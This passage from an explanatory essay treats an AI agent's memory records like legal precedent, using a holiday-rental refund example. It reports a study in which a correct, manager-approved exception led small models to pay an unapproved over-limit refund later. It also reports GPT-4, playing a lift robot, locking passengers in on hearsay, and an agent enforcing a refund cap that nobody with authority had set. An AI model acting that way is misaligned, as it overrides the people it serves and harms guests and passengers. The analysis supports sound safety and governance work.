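The agent might fail to do this if it has recently paid a similar sum that a manager had approved. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, tested such cases on 13 open-weight models small enough to run on one graphics processor. Each model worked through ten requests in a row. In the refund version, the third request was either an ordinary refund or one over the limit that a manager had approved, which the model was right to pay. The seventh was over the limit and had no approval. Other versions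 involved deleting files and removing software packages.

The share of runs without a violation was lower after the approved exception in all 13 models, though in two the drop could have been chance. It fell most in Nemotron-3.5, from 94.5% to 47.1%, and by less than four percentage points in the three least affected models. No decision before the violation was wrong, so a firm searching the log for a mistaken precedent would find none.

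Writing each item's status beside it removed at least 87% of the effect in every model that Tian and colleagues tested this way. They don't count this as a fix, because the status gives the model the answer. But a firm with its approvals on file can use code to look up the answer and to block the payment if there is no approval. Repeated requests were a further risk. When the most affected model received a forbidden request ten times in separate sessions after a correct exception, it complied at least once in about three-quarters of cases.

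### A later ruling against pools

Suppose the agent handling the 250-euro claim also retrieves Record F, which shows that the same manager refused a refund last week to a guest whose pool was closed. That guest had also reported the closure on day one and stayed, and the manager wrote that a pool is an extra. Record F passes all four tests, so the agent must refuse the new guest a refund or distinguish the decision.

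The agent doesn't need to compare dates, because the manager didn't decide anything about pools in Record B. Even if F were older than B, it would prevail over the remark in B, unless the manager had meant that remark as a new instruction. Dates would matter if, in F, the manager had refused a refund for broken *heating* on the same facts as B. The same manager would then have made both heating decisions, so the later one would prevail.

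The agent could distinguish Record F if the new guest had booked a home advertised as "Villa with private pool", because a pool that is the main attraction is not an extra. It couldn't do so just because the two homes are in different towns. If the firm treated managers' decisions only as examples, F would still be much stronger evidence than the remark, because in F the manager was deciding a real claim.

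Ranking by similarity and recency would also put Record F first and lead to the right answer. The two methods give different results mainly when the newest and most similar text comes from someone with no power to decide or only mentions the subject in passing.

### Ordered tests or a single score

A developer could instead give each record points for its source, date, reasons and similarity, and choose the answer with the most points. But points add up, so if a firm's rule gets W points and each weak record gets w points, more than W / w weak records against the rule will outscore it. With 10 points for the rule and half a point for an email, 21 emails are enough, and one person can send them in a few minutes. Raising W only increases the number of emails needed. A developer could cap the total for weak records below W, but the score would then work like an ordered test, because no amount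 of weak evidence could outscore a rule.

The advantages of a sum are that it uses every record, gives partial credit for a near miss, and is less sensitive to a wrong label. Suppose a model or program answers each of the four questions correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors. A genuine, applicable rule then passes all four only 0.95⁴ ≈ 81% of the time, so the agent misses nearly one valid rule in five. In a sum of four equal parts, one wrong label removes at most a quarter of the rule's points.

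Strict tests are better at keeping bad records out. At the same 5% error rate, a record that should fail one test and pass the other three gets through about 4.3% of the time (0.05 × 0.95³), and one that should fail two gets through about 0.23% of the time. Whether losing a good record is worse than accepting a bad one depends on the record. An agent that loses the rule against giving out a host's phone number may reveal the number, and an agent that wrongly accepts a permission may pay out money.

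In one of Liu and Ding's two designs, when the labels leave a record's status uncertain, the code keeps constraints and current preferences but excludes beliefs and unverified facts. A firm could adapt this by having its agent obey doubtful restrictions, and not act on doubtful permissions, until someone checks them.

The procedure needs both ordered tests and a way to add up evidence. Bayes' rule adds up evidence, since multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, and it works well when several independent records bear on one fact, such as the day a pool closed. The ordered tests stop an agent from treating evidence as a substitute for a manager's approval, and step 6 then combines the evidence.

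### The survey's axes and invariants

In the survey *Always-On Agents*, Ding and colleagues approach the same problem from software rather than law. They describe each record along six axes, most of which match a step in the procedure.

| Axis | Question | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | What permits the record to influence an action? | 2 |
| Scope | Which users, tasks, tools and times is it for? | 2 and 4 |
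| Mutability | Can someone revise, replace or lock it? | 1 |
| Provenance | Which source and which changes produced it? | 1, 2 and 6 |
| Recoverability | Can someone undo the decisions it affected? | 8 |
| Actionability | Is it evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment? | 3, in part |

The six axes don't test whether an old case matches a new one. Record B could have a perfect entry on all of them and still be about heating. The survey goes further on repair than the procedure, which only stores the links that a repair would need. Repair is rare in the literature. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues coded, 160 deal with mutability and only 27 with rolling back a decision.

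Ding and colleagues also propose five invariants, which are conditions that should hold whenever a record changes or affects an action:

- **Authority monotonicity.** A record may influence an action only under a current authority, which may narrow but never quietly widen again.
- **Scope non-expansion.** No change may quietly widen the range of cases or people a record applies to.
- **Provenance preservation.** A summary must keep enough of its origin for someone to check and correct it.
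- **Deletion propagation.** Deleting a record must also reach its summaries and other copies.
- **Rollback traceability.** Every action must carry a link to the records that justified it.

The history of the refund cap violates four of them. The refusal in Record C relied on a cap that nobody with authority had set. One host's claim became a policy for every home, and the summary dropped the host's name. Record C has no link to Record E, so a firm that discovers the mistake in E can't easily find the guest it affected. Deletion would also fail to propagate if the firm deleted the host's email but the summary remained.

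The condition on authority looks stricter than the procedure, which lets an outsider's email count as evidence. The actionability axis removes most of this conflict, because Ding and colleagues want stronger authority for records that can do more. A report may therefore inform a decision with much weaker authority than a policy would need.

They also consider the objection that developers are right to leave out these controls because most of what an agent stores is disposable. They answer that the controls matter when a record is both lasting and consequential. The same limit applies to the eight steps. An agent doesn't need them to choose a greeting, and an assistant for one person needs them less than an assistant for a firm with thousands of guests.

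### Systems that call their records precedents

A few developers already use the language of precedent. In the Court of MORNINGSTAR project, AI characters debate software decisions and vote, and the project's index, the *Precedent Database*, marks each ruling as binding, persuasive, distinguished or overruled. To overrule a ruling, a character must make an explicit motion and show that the old ruling was wrong, not merely different. The motion needs a vote and the approval of the character who acts as judge.

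The project's labels are less useful than its rules. All 13 rulings in the index are binding, so that label doesn't help anyone choose between them. Each label also covers a whole ruling, including any remarks in it. "Distinguished" shouldn't be a lasting status, because a court distinguishes a precedent for one new case and leaves it binding for others. The project reports no tests.

*Why two AI agents reading the same prompt make different calls* describes a working log of decisions that A3E Ecosystem built after two of its agents, given the same instructions, disagreed about whether to publish a pricing page without testimonials. An agent now retrieves past decisions that share its tags and must refer the question to a council of seven before departing from them without a clear justification. This resembles a court's duty to follow or distinguish precedent. But the ranking doubles the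 weight of decisions that turned out well and halves the weight of those that didn't, regardless of who had the power to decide. The company says its agents have become more consistent, but it reports no controlled comparison.

Other systems use past cases as guidance. *CyberJurors* (2026) has a model turn the verdicts of 17 human jurors in each online shopping dispute into a guideline for later disputes. *Customize Multi-modal RAI Guardrails with Precedent-based predictions* (2025) puts the reasoning from the closest past case into the prompt when a model checks whether an image breaks a policy. *Giving an AI SOC a Memory*, a blog post about agents that handle security alerts, describes a switch that turns precedents off so the developer can measure whether they help. There seems to be no controlled test of an agent memory that separates binding records from persuasive ones.

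### The wider case for borrowing from law

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues that judges and language models face the same kind of task, applying words written in advance to situations the writers didn't foresee. Past decisions narrow the possible answers but don't always leave just one. When more than one remains, a judge chooses by considering justice or policy, and gives reasons that guide the next judge. The essay compares precedent with a model's training data, but stored records are closer to precedent because an agent can cite a record and a firm can withdraw it. Both are much harder to do with a pattern spread across a model's weights.

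In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) add that disputes between real people have tested and refined legal rules, whereas developers' guidance for models contains far fewer worked cases. They also recommend borrowing from the law of agency, which limits what people acting for others may do and sometimes requires them to ask for clarification, as step 7 does. They regard compliance with law as only a minimum for AI systems.

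*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) shows why written rules alone may not produce consistent decisions. In the study, five open models judged whether responses in real conversations complied with 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the rest in more than half of the conversations. On the five most disputed rules, telling the models how to read the rule, for example narrowly or broadly, generally reduced disagreement, though for some rules only a few of the reading methods helped. The study didn't test precedents, and models can agree on a bad reading.

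One of their examples also shows why the source of a statement matters. GPT-4 played a robot operating a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm. Earlier passengers had told it the government had ordered everyone to stay where they were because of a deadly virus. When a couple asked for the lobby, GPT-4 locked them in the lift for their own safety. He and colleagues present this as a problem of interpretation, but GPT-4 also acted on hearsay. The passengers' report was evidence that an order existed, and a robot that applied step 2 would have tried to confirm the order.

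### What a private memory lacks

A court's decision carries weight partly because of how the court reached it. Two sides argue, the court usually publishes its reasons, and the loser can often appeal. Kolt et al. attribute the advantages of law mainly to its public legitimacy, and contrast law with the policies companies write for their models, often with little outside scrutiny. He et al. note that current alignment methods have nothing comparable to review by an appeals court.

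Record C had none of these safeguards. Nobody argued for the earlier guest, the log contains no reason that anyone could challenge, and no person reviewed the refusal. The firm also isn't neutral, since it saves money whenever its agent refuses a refund. If such refusals bound later agents, the firm would treat its guests more consistently but not more fairly.

This objection is weak against Record A, because a firm may set any lawful reporting deadline without holding a hearing. But it is a good reason not to let an agent's own decisions bind later guests, so step 8 shouldn't turn those decisions into rules until a manager adopts them. The firm can supply some of the missing safeguards by telling guests why it refused them and letting a person hear their complaints. A manager should also review a sample of refusals that nobody complained about, since many guests with a good case will never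 find out that they have one.
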